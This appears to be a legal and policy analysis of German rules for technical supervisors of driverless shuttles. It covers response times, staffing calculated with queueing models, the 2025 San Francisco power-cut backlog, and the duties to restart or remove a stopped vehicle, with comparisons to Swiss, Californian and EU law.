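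Speed matters in a different way in each of these cases. When the shuttle endangers cyclists, somebody has to detect the problem. When the shuttle is on the track, others have to be warned quickly, and when the passenger is sick, somebody has to talk to them quickly. A faster decision on a proposed maneuver isn't the main need in any of these cases, so a single time limit for all answers would work poorly.

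### Rules in Switzerland and California

Switzerland's ordinance *Automatisiertes Fahren* uses the same open wording as German law. It requires an automation system to indicate "with a sufficient time reserve" when a human has to intervene, but gives no figure in seconds. It also requires the system to initiate a risk-minimizing maneuver in certain situations, so Swiss law, like German law, relies on the vehicle to act when a person might not.

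California's Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law whose rules for driverless fleets apply from July 2026, lets emergency officials send a company an electronic message marking off an area. The company must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid that area within two minutes of receiving the message.

The two-minute limit applies to requests from the emergency services rather than from the vehicle, and the company is responsible for meeting it, not the individual supervisor. Both choices are sensible, because a fire crew can know that a street must be cleared before any vehicle can detect it, and a company can hire more staff or automate the instruction, which a supervisor handling several alerts cannot do. The limit covers only the instruction to the fleet, so a stationary vehicle may take longer than two minutes to get out of the way.

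The supervisor's duties in the German Act include no comparable deadline for answering the emergency services. The government expected supervisors to contact these services where necessary, but did not say how quickly a supervisor must answer a call from the fire brigade.

### How Germany could set a limit

The Bundestag could have added a response time in 2026, but the enacted text leaves the wording on time unchanged, as did the government's draft. That draft, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), changed Section 1e so that a European type approval can replace the KBA's operating permit. A vehicle with European approval must still meet the Act's own technical requirements, including the requirement to contact its supervisor with a sufficient time reserve.

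Setting a maximum response time might not require another change to the Act. The Bundestag bill authorized the transport ministry to regulate, with the Bundesrat's consent, how supervisors approve maneuvers and deactivate vehicles, which would cover such a limit. Authorities could also set limits in individual cases, because the KBA can attach conditions to an operating permit and a road authority can attach them to an operating area. An authority might accept longer waits on a wide industrial road than in a narrow street next to a fire station.

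Manufacturers could help by stating the response time their vehicles are designed for. The ordinance already requires an operating manual that sets out the roles and duties of the people involved and the measures to take when something goes wrong. If the manual also included this response time, for example 30 seconds, the keeper would know how to staff its control center, and the authority could check whether the plan was realistic.

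The main objection to a time limit is that it could encourage careless approvals. A supervisor with five seconds left might approve a maneuver without studying the picture, turning a harmless delay into a danger. This objection is convincing for decisions about maneuvers but much weaker for the first contact. A rule could require somebody to accept the alert and speak to the passengers within, say, 30 seconds, and set no deadline for the decision itself. If a shuttle is blocking an emergency route, the limit could apply to starting a suitable response, such as sending somebody to the scene, so that the supervisor would never have to approve an unsafe maneuver to meet it.

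To enforce any time limit, the authorities would need to know when each request began. Level 3 cars must record requests to take over. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, this is a way to find out after an accident whether the driver reacted too late or the system failed. Section 1g's list of data that driverless vehicles must record includes the times of approvals but does not expressly include the times of requests.

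An investigator could often estimate the wait from other data. The vehicle also stores its speed and the state of its lights, so the records should show when it stopped and switched on its hazard lights. If that happened at 14:05:10 and the approval came at 14:09:25, the shuttle waited four minutes and 15 seconds. The investigator still could not tell how much of that time the request spent in a queue and how much the supervisor spent looking at it. An unanswered request has no approval time, so any average based on approvals would leave out the worst delays. Recording when each request was sent and when a supervisor first opened it would solve both problems.

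## How fast and how often remote staff answer in practice

German law does not set a response time for the supervisor, so it depends on how quickly a person can understand a distant traffic scene and how many other vehicles are waiting for that person. No German service appears to carry the public without staff on site, so nobody can yet measure response times in regular German operation. The evidence comes from experiments, German development projects and driverless services in the United States. Remote staff in the United States work under different laws and do not have a technical supervisor's statutory duties.

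### Understanding a distant scene

A supervisor who opens a request has to see what is on the road, work out what it means and judge what is likely to happen next, which psychologists call situation awareness. In *Autonom und unfallfrei* (2021), a concept paper written mostly at TU Dresden, Dix, Helmert and colleagues collected figures from earlier experiments on how long this takes. People taking over from an automated car perceived the important objects within five to eight seconds, but needed more than 20 seconds to understand what other road users were doing. In a 2004 study, people operating vehicles from outside took between 29 seconds and more than 162 seconds to gain situation awareness, depending on the problem.

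A technical supervisor may be faster than this, because cameras and displays have improved since 2004 and approving one proposed maneuver for a stopped shuttle takes less understanding than driving. Still, given these figures, it seems unrealistic to expect an answer within a few seconds from someone who has not been following the trip and faces an unfamiliar scene.

Switching between vehicles also takes time. In a study of search and rescue robots that Dix and colleagues cite, remote operators spent 30% of their time finding out what was going on. A supervisor who switches from one shuttle to another has to work out what is happening on a new street, and may find that the scene has changed when they return to the first shuttle.

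Dix and colleagues also warn that too little work can reduce a person's capacity to cope with a sudden demand. They expect supervisors to alternate between idle hours and peaks when several vehicles need attention at once. Giving each supervisor fewer vehicles, the obvious remedy for slow answers, may therefore shorten the queue but leave the supervisor less alert when a request arrives.

### Experiments on the supervisor's job

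The experiment closest to the German rules comes from the German Aerospace Center. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*, tested a control desk with 34 people whose professional backgrounds met the legal criteria for technical supervisors. Its seven screens showed live video, a map, the state of the fleet and a list of open requests.

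Participants handled three simulated situations. In one, a puddle reflected roadside buildings, and the participant had to recognize that the reflections were not obstacles before clearing the vehicle to continue. In another, the participant placed waypoints on a map for the vehicle to follow. In the third, the participant chose a different route. To add mental load, the researchers also gave participants the n-back task, a memory exercise in which a person compares each new item with one from a few steps earlier.

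Schrank and colleagues split the response into reaction time, from when the request appears until it is accepted, and completion time, from acceptance to the solution. They found that participants understood the situations well enough and resolved them quickly, even with the memory exercise. Participants also rated the desk's usability favorably.

This is good evidence that qualified people can do the job at a well-designed desk, but weaker evidence about a working control center, because the participants had trained for a small set of routine tasks and knew that requests would come. The researchers treat the memory exercise as a possible substitute for the load of helping several vehicles, but it does not include a second traffic scene that a supervisor could confuse with the first, and no passengers are waiting for its result.

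In *Introducing ROADS*, by Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), 23 participants with no background in the industry guided simulated cars through roadworks on a three-lane road. One to four cars needed help at the same time, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through. Each participant handled 30 requests in total, using three methods: choosing one of several paths that the system proposed, placing waypoints, and drawing a path with the mouse.

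Participants preferred choosing a proposed path and rated this method the most usable, although it scored lower on satisfaction. They resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw paths. Colley and colleagues concluded that people can handle several requests at once but perform worse when they do. In their pilot tests, four simultaneous requests were already very demanding.

The amount of input probably explains part of the difference. At the initial zoom level, participants needed at least three inputs per car to choose a path, seven to set waypoints and ten to draw a path. For four cars in two minutes, that makes at least 12 inputs with chosen paths and 40, or one every three seconds, with drawn paths. A vehicle that proposes good maneuvers could save a German supervisor a lot of time, because approving a proposal takes much less work than specifying a maneuver.

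The setting differed from German practice in ways that could skew the results in either direction. The simulated cars arrived at about 120 km/h, whereas a German shuttle that needs approval to break a traffic rule has already stopped. But the participants had no passengers to speak to, and the simulation left out transmission delay.

Colley and colleagues also describe an earlier study from the HAVOC project, in which 15 people each monitored ten automated trucks and helped with five events. Ten trucks per person seems close to a realistic ratio, but we can learn little from five events about what happens when several requests are waiting at once. The participants mainly complained that they had too little information, for example because they couldn't see all around the truck.

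A better workstation may shorten response times without changing staffing. The German Aerospace Center dissertation *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface* reports significantly lower mental workload and better situation awareness among operators. It suggests that a future interface could adapt to the circumstances or to the operator's state. Such an interface could help in quiet periods as well as busy ones, for instance by showing more information when a supervisor has had nothing to do for a while.

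### The control center for trucks

German projects have also built control centers for real vehicles. The manufacturer MAN led the largest truck project, ATLAS-L4, which ran from January 2022 to June 2025 and aimed to show that driverless trucks can operate safely on German motorways between logistics hubs. *Schlussbericht* (Schulz, Schenkel and Petry, 2025), the federal motorway company's final report, describes the control center as a separate application, connected to the truck by a communications link and meant to put the technical supervisor's role into practice.

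The Technical University of Munich worked out how a supervisor would interact with the truck. The motorway company developed a digital system for approving operating areas. This system can also hold driving restrictions for construction sites, and the project designed it to work with the control center. If the control center knows about a closed lane before a truck sets out, it can plan around the closure so that the truck does not have to ask for help there, which saves more time than answering the request quickly.

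Another partner, the research company WIVW, built a desk for steering a virtual truck in a driving simulator. The project used it to develop and evaluate requirements for remote driving. Reaction times at such a desk would not show how long a technical supervisor takes to respond, because a remote driver watches the road continuously and already knows the scene when something happens.

Andersson et al. studied the same kind of hub-to-hub transport in a simulator and ranked the tasks by how often they arise. Supervision is always relevant, remote assistance sometimes, and remote driving rarely, though it is presumably critical when needed. Public information on how often requests occur is not much more precise than "sometimes".

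### What American operators disclose

In February 2026 US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their automated vehicles. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, called the figures trade secrets. May Mobility argued that they would mislead because companies do not measure them in a standard way. This is a reasonable concern, since one company might count every request and another only those that a person answered, but a common definition would solve it. Without the figures, nobody outside the companies can calculate how many staff a fleet needs.

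In its letter to the senator, Motional wrote that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. The vehicles have evidently become better at getting around obstacles, but the percentages do not show whether the total number of requests has fallen. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, gave no response time in its letter. It explained that a truck must remain safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. The German government reasoned in the same way.

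Waymo disclosed more about speed, writing in its letter that the average time between a request and the delivery of advice is "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the agent's review. Its agents wait in a pool and answer one request at a time, so an agent's next request may come from a different car.

Some waits may be very long even though Waymo's average is measured in seconds, and Waymo did not publish the slowest cases. The average also includes easy tasks, such as checking whether a car is clean or empty. A German supervisor deciding whether a shuttle may cross a solid line will usually have more to look at.

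Several companies also reported how long a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the remote staff. The table combines figures from the letters and from Markey's office.

| Company | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|
| Waymo, centers in the United States | 150 milliseconds (median) |
| Waymo, centers abroad | 250 milliseconds (median) |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds, at worst 500 |
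| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the staff, 80 back to the vehicle |
| Zoox | At worst 333 milliseconds |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers the differences a safety concern and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. A signal delay of half a second each way would add only one second to a decision that takes ten or twenty seconds.

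A fast answer can also be wrong. According to Markey's office, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This case is a reason to judge a control center by more than speed, although it does not show how often such errors happen. Waymo measures its agents' correctness as well as their handling time.

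### How many vehicles Waymo has per agent

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. The ratio on the road is lower, because some of the vehicles are always charging, being cleaned or waiting in a depot.

The same page reports more than four million miles and more than 400,000 rides a week. If cars in service averaged 15 miles per hour including stops, covering four million miles would take about 1,600 cars on the road at a time, or 23 per agent. Another calculation avoids the guess about speed. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. This includes the time agents spend waiting for requests, so the average ride must need less help than that.

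A German keeper could not simply copy this ratio. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. A German shuttle often could not, because a vehicle without conventional controls needs the supervisor's prompt to leave the minimal risk condition. Requests that a Waymo car would resolve itself could therefore stay in the queue until somebody dealt with them.

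Waymo has a separate team that contacts riders when a trip is interrupted. In Germany, the supervisor does this. A two-minute conversation with a worried passenger would take longer than many decisions about the vehicle.

### What a ratio implies for the wait

One supervisor may look after several vehicles, but the Road Traffic Act sets no maximum number.

A simple queue shows how the number of vehicles affects the wait. Suppose each vehicle sends one request an hour at random times, and a supervisor needs two minutes per request on average, with many short cases and a few long ones. These values are only illustrative, since no German operator has published real ones. A supervisor with n vehicles is then busy for a share ρ = n/30 of the time. In the standard model for such a queue, which assumes exponentially distributed handling times, the mean wait before the supervisor opens a request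 is

2ρ/(1 − ρ) minutes.

With ten vehicles, ρ is one third and the mean wait is one minute. The table also includes teams that share a single queue, which require a longer formula.

| Staffing | Share of time busy | Mean wait | Requests waiting over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 supervisor, 10 vehicles | 33% | 1 minute | 1% |
| 1 supervisor, 20 vehicles | 67% | 4 minutes | 13% |
| 1 supervisor, 25 vehicles | 83% | 10 minutes | 36% |
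| 2 supervisors, 50 vehicles | 83% | 4.5 minutes | 14% |
| 10 supervisors, 250 vehicles | 83% | 35 seconds | Almost none |

Increasing the fleet from ten vehicles to 25 multiplies the work by two and a half but the wait by ten, because a busy supervisor has few free minutes to catch up after several requests happen to arrive close together. At 30 vehicles, requests arrive as fast as the supervisor can answer them, and in this model the queue has no stable average length.

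Sharing requests among supervisors shortens waits because one supervisor can take the next request while a colleague deals with a long one. The last three rows all have 25 vehicles per supervisor, yet the mean wait ranges from ten minutes to 35 seconds. A legal limit of, say, 25 vehicles per person would therefore be a poor guide to how long passengers wait. It would be too lenient for a small operator with one supervisor and could be needlessly strict for a large control center.

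The services that Germany is likely to see first would be awkward to staff. A town with four shuttles would keep its supervisor busy only 13% of the time but would still need someone to cover breaks. May Mobility gives its remote staff ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. A lone supervisor on the same schedule would leave the shuttles without cover for about an eighth of the day, which would be hard to reconcile with the keeper's duty to show that supervision is possible at all times. Several towns could use the same commercial provider, whose staff would handle requests from all of them in one queue.

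The model's simplifications affect its results. If every request took exactly two minutes, the mean waits for a single supervisor would be half as long. The formula also assumes that new requests keep arriving at the same rate during a delay, although a shuttle that is already waiting would normally not send another. Allowing for this reduces the mean wait to about four minutes for one supervisor with 25 vehicles and a little over two minutes for two supervisors sharing 50, so sharing still shortens the wait.

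### When all the vehicles ask at once

The more serious simplification is treating the requests as independent, because in real traffic one event can affect a whole fleet. If all 25 vehicles ask for help in the same minute and a supervisor needs two minutes for each, the last one waits 48 minutes and the average wait is 24 minutes. Sharing requests among supervisors no longer helps, because ten supervisors with 250 simultaneous requests also need 48 minutes to reach the last vehicles.

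Waits grow longer if the vehicles soon need help again. Suppose a fault affects every traffic light in a district and each shuttle reaches another light after driving for three minutes. The supervisor needs 50 minutes to help all 25 shuttles once, so each shuttle would wait about 45 minutes at every light.

Such a surge in requests occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they may go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a sharp rise in confirmation requests caused a backlog. Some cars waited for delayed answers and added to the congestion.

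In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that it detected the first dark traffic signals at noon and that its cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo pointed out that the total also includes ordinary traffic jams and stops caused by other drivers, so it is not a count of slow answers. Waymo did not say how many requests its agents received or how long the longest wait was.

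*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, so stopping new trips evidently did not clear the streets quickly.

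The backlog also delayed people trying to report the problem. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that Waymo apologized at a city hearing and said the surge had delayed both its remote assistance and its hotline. A control center that uses the same staff to answer vehicles and emergency services could easily have the same problem.

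SFMTA says its figures are incomplete because city staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. It also says the effects of the power cut are hard to separate from those of the stranded cars. The individual delays are still well documented, with times for dispatches and calls.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". This seems right for the individual cars, since each one stopped and requested confirmation in uncertain situations, as its designers intended. But requesting confirmation at dark traffic lights was also a software design choice, and it caused the surge. Waymo wrote that it had introduced these checks early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet.

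Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff might have to free particular cars first. Answering requests in the order they arrive can then waste time. If the front car in a line of five sends its request last, the four behind it can't move until staff clear it, even if their own requests have already been approved.

A surge in requests lasts longer than simple arithmetic suggests because blocked streets cause new requests, passengers call to ask what is happening, and supervisors lose time whenever they switch to another scene. Some supervisors may also be working on a long case when the surge begins.

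### Preparing for a surge in Germany

Dark traffic lights alone might cause fewer requests in Germany. When the lights are off, the junction's priority signs apply, and a shuttle that obeys them does not need permission to break a rule. Lights stuck on red would be harder to manage, because each shuttle would need its own approval to continue.

Since the power cut, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having no power, so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests. A German keeper could do the same, because the information would help the shuttles follow the ordinary rules. But the keeper could hardly approve driving through every red light in a district with one click, since the supervisor has to assess each maneuver that a vehicle displays.

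Limiting the number of vehicles on the road is a simpler measure. Zoox wrote to Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, calls in more staff or transfers work to another center. A keeper could decide that no shuttle starts a new trip while, for example, more than three requests are waiting. The limit would have to take effect early, because the worst hours in San Francisco came after Waymo had stopped taking passengers.

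A keeper could start planning its staffing from the rate of requests in its test records. That rate may be too low for regular service, because a supervisor on site can sort out some problems before they become requests. Simulator trials with the keeper's own supervisors could supply the handling times. The trials should include conversations with passengers and some cases the supervisors do not expect, because times from trained people doing familiar tasks will understate how long requests take in practice.

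American operating figures would be a poor substitute for either number, because the duties differ and the American cars can resolve their own requests. San Francisco is more useful as a scenario for an exercise. The keeper could have every simulated shuttle stop and ask for help within a minute, add calls from passengers and the fire brigade, and record how long each shuttle and caller waits. Before approving a larger fleet, a road authority could ask for those results, including the longest wait, to check whether supervision would cope with many requests at once.

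## Restarting or removing a stopped vehicle

Before sending a stopped shuttle on, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay and arrange whatever is needed to secure traffic, under Section 1f(2) of the Road Traffic Act. Section 14(3) of the 2022 ordinance then requires the supervisor to investigate why the shuttle entered the minimal risk condition and whether it had to. However, a shuttle that endangers or obstructs traffic must leave the road before anyone investigates, and after a defect, a person must drive the shuttle manually.

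### Passengers and the scene

The transport ministry's reasons for the ordinance, in the Bundesrat's *Verordnung zur Regelung des Betriebs von Kraftfahrzeugen mit automatisierter und autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2022), give examples of what a control center needs for this work: monitors that show the vehicle's surroundings, systems for talking to passengers and other road users, unmistakable signals when the supervisor has to act, and input devices for doing so.

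The ministry did not mention a view of the interior. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026), a paper on how vehicles leave the minimal risk condition, says the European Union's regulation on automated driving systems is stricter on this point. If the manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote operator, the system must let that person see both the inside of the vehicle and its surroundings.

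An interior camera is most useful when nobody answers the intercom. WinFuture's *Feuerwehr alarmiert* (2026) describes emergency call-outs to American robotaxis because passengers had fallen asleep. Without a camera, a German supervisor could not tell whether a passenger was asleep, unconscious or no longer in the vehicle, and would have to send help to be safe. The supervisor also needs to know who is on board before restarting the vehicle, since a passenger may have climbed out to see what is wrong.

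Securing the scene is harder from a distance. The shuttle switches on its hazard lights, but it cannot set up a warning triangle. Bitkom lists placing the triangle among several duties in the rules of the road that assume a human driver and need adapting. The supervisor could ask a passenger to place it on a quiet street, but on a fast road it would be better to call the police than to send an untrained passenger into traffic.

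### Why it stopped and whether it had to

The investigation covers what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary. If a shuttle stops for a drifting plastic bag, the trigger is clear but the stop was unnecessary. An unnecessary stop does not prevent the shuttle from continuing, but it is worth recording because a series of them would point to a weakness in the software.

The ordinance does not specify how thorough the investigation must be. If a shuttle has stopped behind a broken-down van, a look at the camera picture should be enough, since the van and the solid line explain the stop. An unexplained stop is more difficult, because the ordinance requires only an investigation, which the supervisor could complete without finding a cause. The ministry's reasons in the Bundesrat document require the supervisor to establish the cause before the vehicle may leave. This stricter version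 is safer, as an unexplained stop may be the first sign of a defect.

Kröger and Brettin point out that the remote operator's main source of data about a stationary vehicle is the vehicle's own system, including its sensors. A supervisor checking whether a camera has failed may therefore be relying on images from that camera. Kröger and Brettin suggest using other sources, such as technical services, when the vehicle cannot supply reliable data.

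The supervisor must also document the result. The ordinance does not expressly require this before the restart, so a supervisor could release the shuttle and write the note afterwards. It is also unclear how long the note must be kept. Section 13 requires keepers to store reports on maintenance and "further examinations" for six months and then delete them, but that phrase may only cover workshop examinations of the vehicle.

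Writing even a short note takes time away from other vehicles. In the queue model used above, requests to a supervisor with ten vehicles wait one minute on average. If investigating and documenting add a minute to every request, the average wait rises to three minutes. Software that fills in the time, place and trigger automatically would avoid most of this added delay.

### Who may end the stop

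The first annex of the ordinance expressly requires the supervisor's prompt before a vehicle without conventional controls, such as a steering wheel and pedals, can leave the minimal risk condition. It has no equivalent sentence for other vehicles, presumably because somebody can get in and drive them. The investigation still comes first for both kinds, and the ministry's reasons do not distinguish between them.

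European and Swiss law handle the restart differently. The table relies on Kröger and Brettin for everything except the German rules.

| Rules | What has to happen before the vehicle leaves |
|---|---|
| Germany | The supervisor investigates the stop and, if the vehicle has no conventional controls, prompts it to leave |
| European Union | The vehicle's self-checks, an operator on board or a remote operator confirm that the cause is gone |
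| Switzerland | The operator checks the maneuver that the vehicle proposes; if the vehicle cannot leave by itself, only a remote driver on site may move it |
| ISO 23793-1, an international standard | A human interacts with the system |

The European regulation lets the manufacturer use self-checks, a human, or both. A shuttle that stopped in a cloudburst could therefore set off again by itself once the rain had eased. This would help most when the control center is overloaded, because the shuttle would not have to wait for a human. However, the system that clears the vehicle to drive may be the one that caused the stop.

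The European wording is stricter in another respect, because it requires that the cause of the stop no longer be present, whereas the German rule requires only that the supervisor has looked into it. If a shuttle has stopped behind a van, the van is still in the road when the supervisor approves the pass. Read literally, the European rule would keep the shuttle there until somebody towed the van away, unless the manufacturer did not treat such a wait as a minimal risk condition.

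A shuttle with European approval might therefore be able to restart without help. In Germany, its supervisor would presumably still have to investigate each stop, because Section 14 of the ordinance regulates the supervisor's conduct, not the vehicle's equipment.

### Driving manually after a defect

If a defect in the vehicle caused the stop, the ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires the supervisor to take over driving manually until the defect has been lastingly (nachhaltig) repaired. Under the ministry's stated reasons, somebody must either repair the vehicle before it leaves or drive it. The purpose is to keep defective vehicles from driving themselves in traffic.

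The word "lastingly" matters for faults that come and go. Restarting the computer may bring back a shuttle's failed radar sensor, but if nobody knows why the sensor failed, it could fail again at the next junction. A restart alone should therefore not count as a repair.

Every driverless vehicle must have some means of manual driving, even if it has no steering wheel. The annex allows two arrangements:

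- For speeds above walking pace, the vehicle needs a driver's seat.
- At walking pace, a person outside may use a remote control from no more than 6 meters away, measured in a straight line. The manufacturer must build in a technical safeguard that enforces the distance.

A supervisor in a control center 50 kilometers away can approve a maneuver remotely, but needs someone next to a stopped shuttle to restart or remove it. Section 14(3) assigns the manual driving to the supervisor personally, but Section 14(2) lets the supervisor use trained helpers, who may drive manually if they hold the right licence. In practice, a keeper with a distant control center needs a field crew near the operating area, or a contract with a company that has one. The keeper must also have written instructions ready for manual driving.

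From six meters away, the operator can see a child step toward the shuttle but not what is happening on its far side, so a second crew member would be useful in a busy street. Distance is the greater limitation, since returning a shuttle to a depot two kilometers away at 6 km/h takes 20 minutes, with the operator walking beside it and traffic building up behind. For anything longer than a move to the nearest parking space, a recovery truck makes more sense.

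The rule makes little allowance for partial failures. Kröger and Brettin give the example of a vehicle that has lost its backup power supply but can still drive. In Germany, a stop caused by that loss would normally end the automated trip. Kröger and Brettin built decision trees for five causes of a stop, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight experts. In many branches, the vehicle returned to traffic temporarily, sometimes with part of its system defective. They considered only private cars, and the trees contain no probabilities, so they do not show how common such cases would be. The German rule is simple and spares the supervisor a difficult judgment, but a crew will sometimes have to attend a vehicle that could have reached the depot safely.

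### Removing a vehicle that blocks traffic

The investigation and the manual driving may take too long when the road is blocked. Section 14(3) therefore makes an exception to the duties to investigate first and to drive manually after a defect. If the minimal risk condition endangers the safety and flow of traffic, the vehicle must leave the road space (Straßenraum) without delay. The supervisor investigates afterwards, using the stored driving data.

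The sentence does not specify who must remove the vehicle. Since the sentence is in the section on the supervisor, the supervisor presumably has to arrange the removal, with the keeper providing the crew and the truck.

It is not obvious how the duty applies to a shuttle that still works, but it should lapse once the shuttle has safely resumed its trip, because the duty depends on the minimal risk condition being the source of the danger. A shuttle waiting behind a van in the only lane obstructs traffic, so a literal reading might require taking it off the road entirely, but it would be absurd to send a recovery truck for a vehicle that could drive on. A quick look at the camera picture will usually be enough investigation to let the shuttle continue.

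Section 15 of the ordinance reserves the stored data for the KBA and the road authority, which may use them only to check compliance with the permits. Read literally, this would bar the supervisor from data that Section 14 requires the supervisor to use in the later investigation. The ministry's reasons support a narrower reading, because they describe the restriction as a limit on what the authorities may do with the data. Even without that reading, the more specific rule in Section 14 should prevail for the investigation.

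Firefighters or police officers may reach the shuttle before the keeper's crew. They must have up-to-date instructions for shutting down its autonomous functions after an accident, but shutting these down does not move the shuttle, and they may not have its hand control. Bitkom criticizes the lack of specific rules on how emergency crews should deal with the vehicle and its supervisor, and proposes California's protocol as a model.

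### A shuttle in a one-way street at rush hour

Suppose a shuttle without a steering wheel is carrying four passengers along a single-lane, one-way street with parked cars on both sides. The street carries 300 vehicles an hour. The shuttle stops 250 meters before the nearest free parking bay, too far away to detect it. The times below are invented but plausible.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:10:00 | A front sensor fails, and the shuttle slows to walking pace with its hazard lights on |
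| 17:10:40 | The shuttle finds no gap between the parked cars, stops in the lane and alerts the supervisor |
| 17:11:10 | The supervisor opens the alert, speaks to the passengers and checks the cameras |
| 17:12:00 | The supervisor sees cars waiting behind the shuttle and calls the field crew |
| 17:13:00 | The passengers get out onto the sidewalk |
| 17:30:00 | The crew arrives after an 18-minute drive |
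| 17:33:10 | A crew member has connected the hand control and begins walking the shuttle to the bay |
| 17:35:40 | The shuttle reaches the bay, and the lane is clear |
| 18:20:00 | A recovery truck takes the shuttle away |
| Later that evening | The supervisor investigates the stop from the stored data and documents the result |

The shuttle blocks the lane for 25 minutes, during which 125 vehicles arrive. If none turns off earlier, they form a queue about 875 meters long. The supervisor takes 30 seconds to open the alert. Responding instantly would shorten the blockage by only 2%, while stationing the crew nine minutes away instead of 18 would shorten it by more than a third.

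So after a defect, the travel time of the crew sent to the vehicle matters most. Neither Section 14 nor the keeper's proof that deactivation and approval are possible at all times covers this time. A road authority could address this by attaching a condition to its approval, for instance that a crew must be able to reach any single-lane street in the area within ten minutes at rush hour.

If the shuttle had stopped because it mistook a plastic bag for an obstacle, no crew would have been needed. The supervisor could have recognized the mistake and let the shuttle continue at 17:13, and the stop would have delayed about a dozen vehicles.

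There may also be a faster way to move the defective shuttle. The exception suspends the duty to drive manually, and the annex's ban on reactivating the autonomous function during an impairment applies only to vehicles with conventional controls. On a literal reading, the supervisor could therefore have the shuttle creep to the bay using its emergency driving function, clearing the lane by about 17:16. But the ordinance places the later investigation after the vehicle's Abtransport, which suggests that somebody hauls it away, and the ministry wanted to keep defective vehicles from driving themselves. Until the ministry or the KBA clarified the point, a cautious keeper would wait for the crew. If the remaining sensors can reliably detect people in front of the shuttle, moving it at walking pace for two and a half minutes seems preferable to leaving the street blocked for another 20.

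### The dispute over the removal duty

In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) compare how German, British, European and UN rules use the words "safety" and "risk". They call the removal rule self-contradictory because a minimal risk condition always leaves some risk. If any remaining risk counts as a danger to traffic, every vehicle that stops as the law requires would immediately have to leave the road. They see this as part of a wider flaw in the ordinance, which in several places seems to demand that driverless vehicles pose no danger at all. The European and UN rules, by contrast, require the absence of "unreasonable" risk, and the British act sets an "acceptably safe" standard.

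The contradiction is less severe than it looks, because the lowest risk a vehicle can achieve may still be too high for a busy street. A law can sensibly require a vehicle to stop in the best place available and people to then move it somewhere better. Nolte and colleagues also cite German legal writing that defines a risk as a harm that is theoretically possible but practically unlikely. If a "danger" must be more than a risk in this sense, the small risk left by a well-parked shuttle would not trigger the removal duty.

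Their criticism of the threshold is stronger. The ordinance does not specify how much danger or obstruction is enough, and almost any vehicle standing in a traffic lane impairs the flow. Wording like that of the ordinance's risk standard for operating areas, which compares risk with that of ordinary local traffic, would give supervisors a baseline for judging a stop.

Kröger and Brettin argue that moving a vehicle can be more dangerous than leaving it. A damaged vehicle may swerve into the next lane, the connection may drop during the move, and drivers used to a stationary obstacle may not expect it to move. A supervisor may have to choose between two unacceptable risks. The German duty does not mention this choice, but it rules out only culpable delay. A supervisor who waits for the police to close a motorway lane before moving a shuttle is hardly to blame for the wait.

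They also claim that existing rules contain no information about a vehicle that has a persistent fault and must leave the road. This is too strong for Germany, where Section 14(3) requires manual driving after a defect and removal when traffic is at risk. They are right that the section gives no guidance on choosing between driving the vehicle slowly, towing it and leaving it where it is. Brettin is an author of both papers, so the two critiques are not independent.

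Bitkom's more practical objection concerns where the vehicle has to go. A parking bay at the side of the street is still part of the road space. On the literal wording, the keeper in the example therefore fulfills the duty only when the truck takes the shuttle away, 44 minutes after it reaches the bay at 17:35:40. Bitkom wants the rule to follow the practice for conventional vehicles, which may stay in the road space if they are parked safely and lawfully. It argues that requiring more could create avoidable logistical work.

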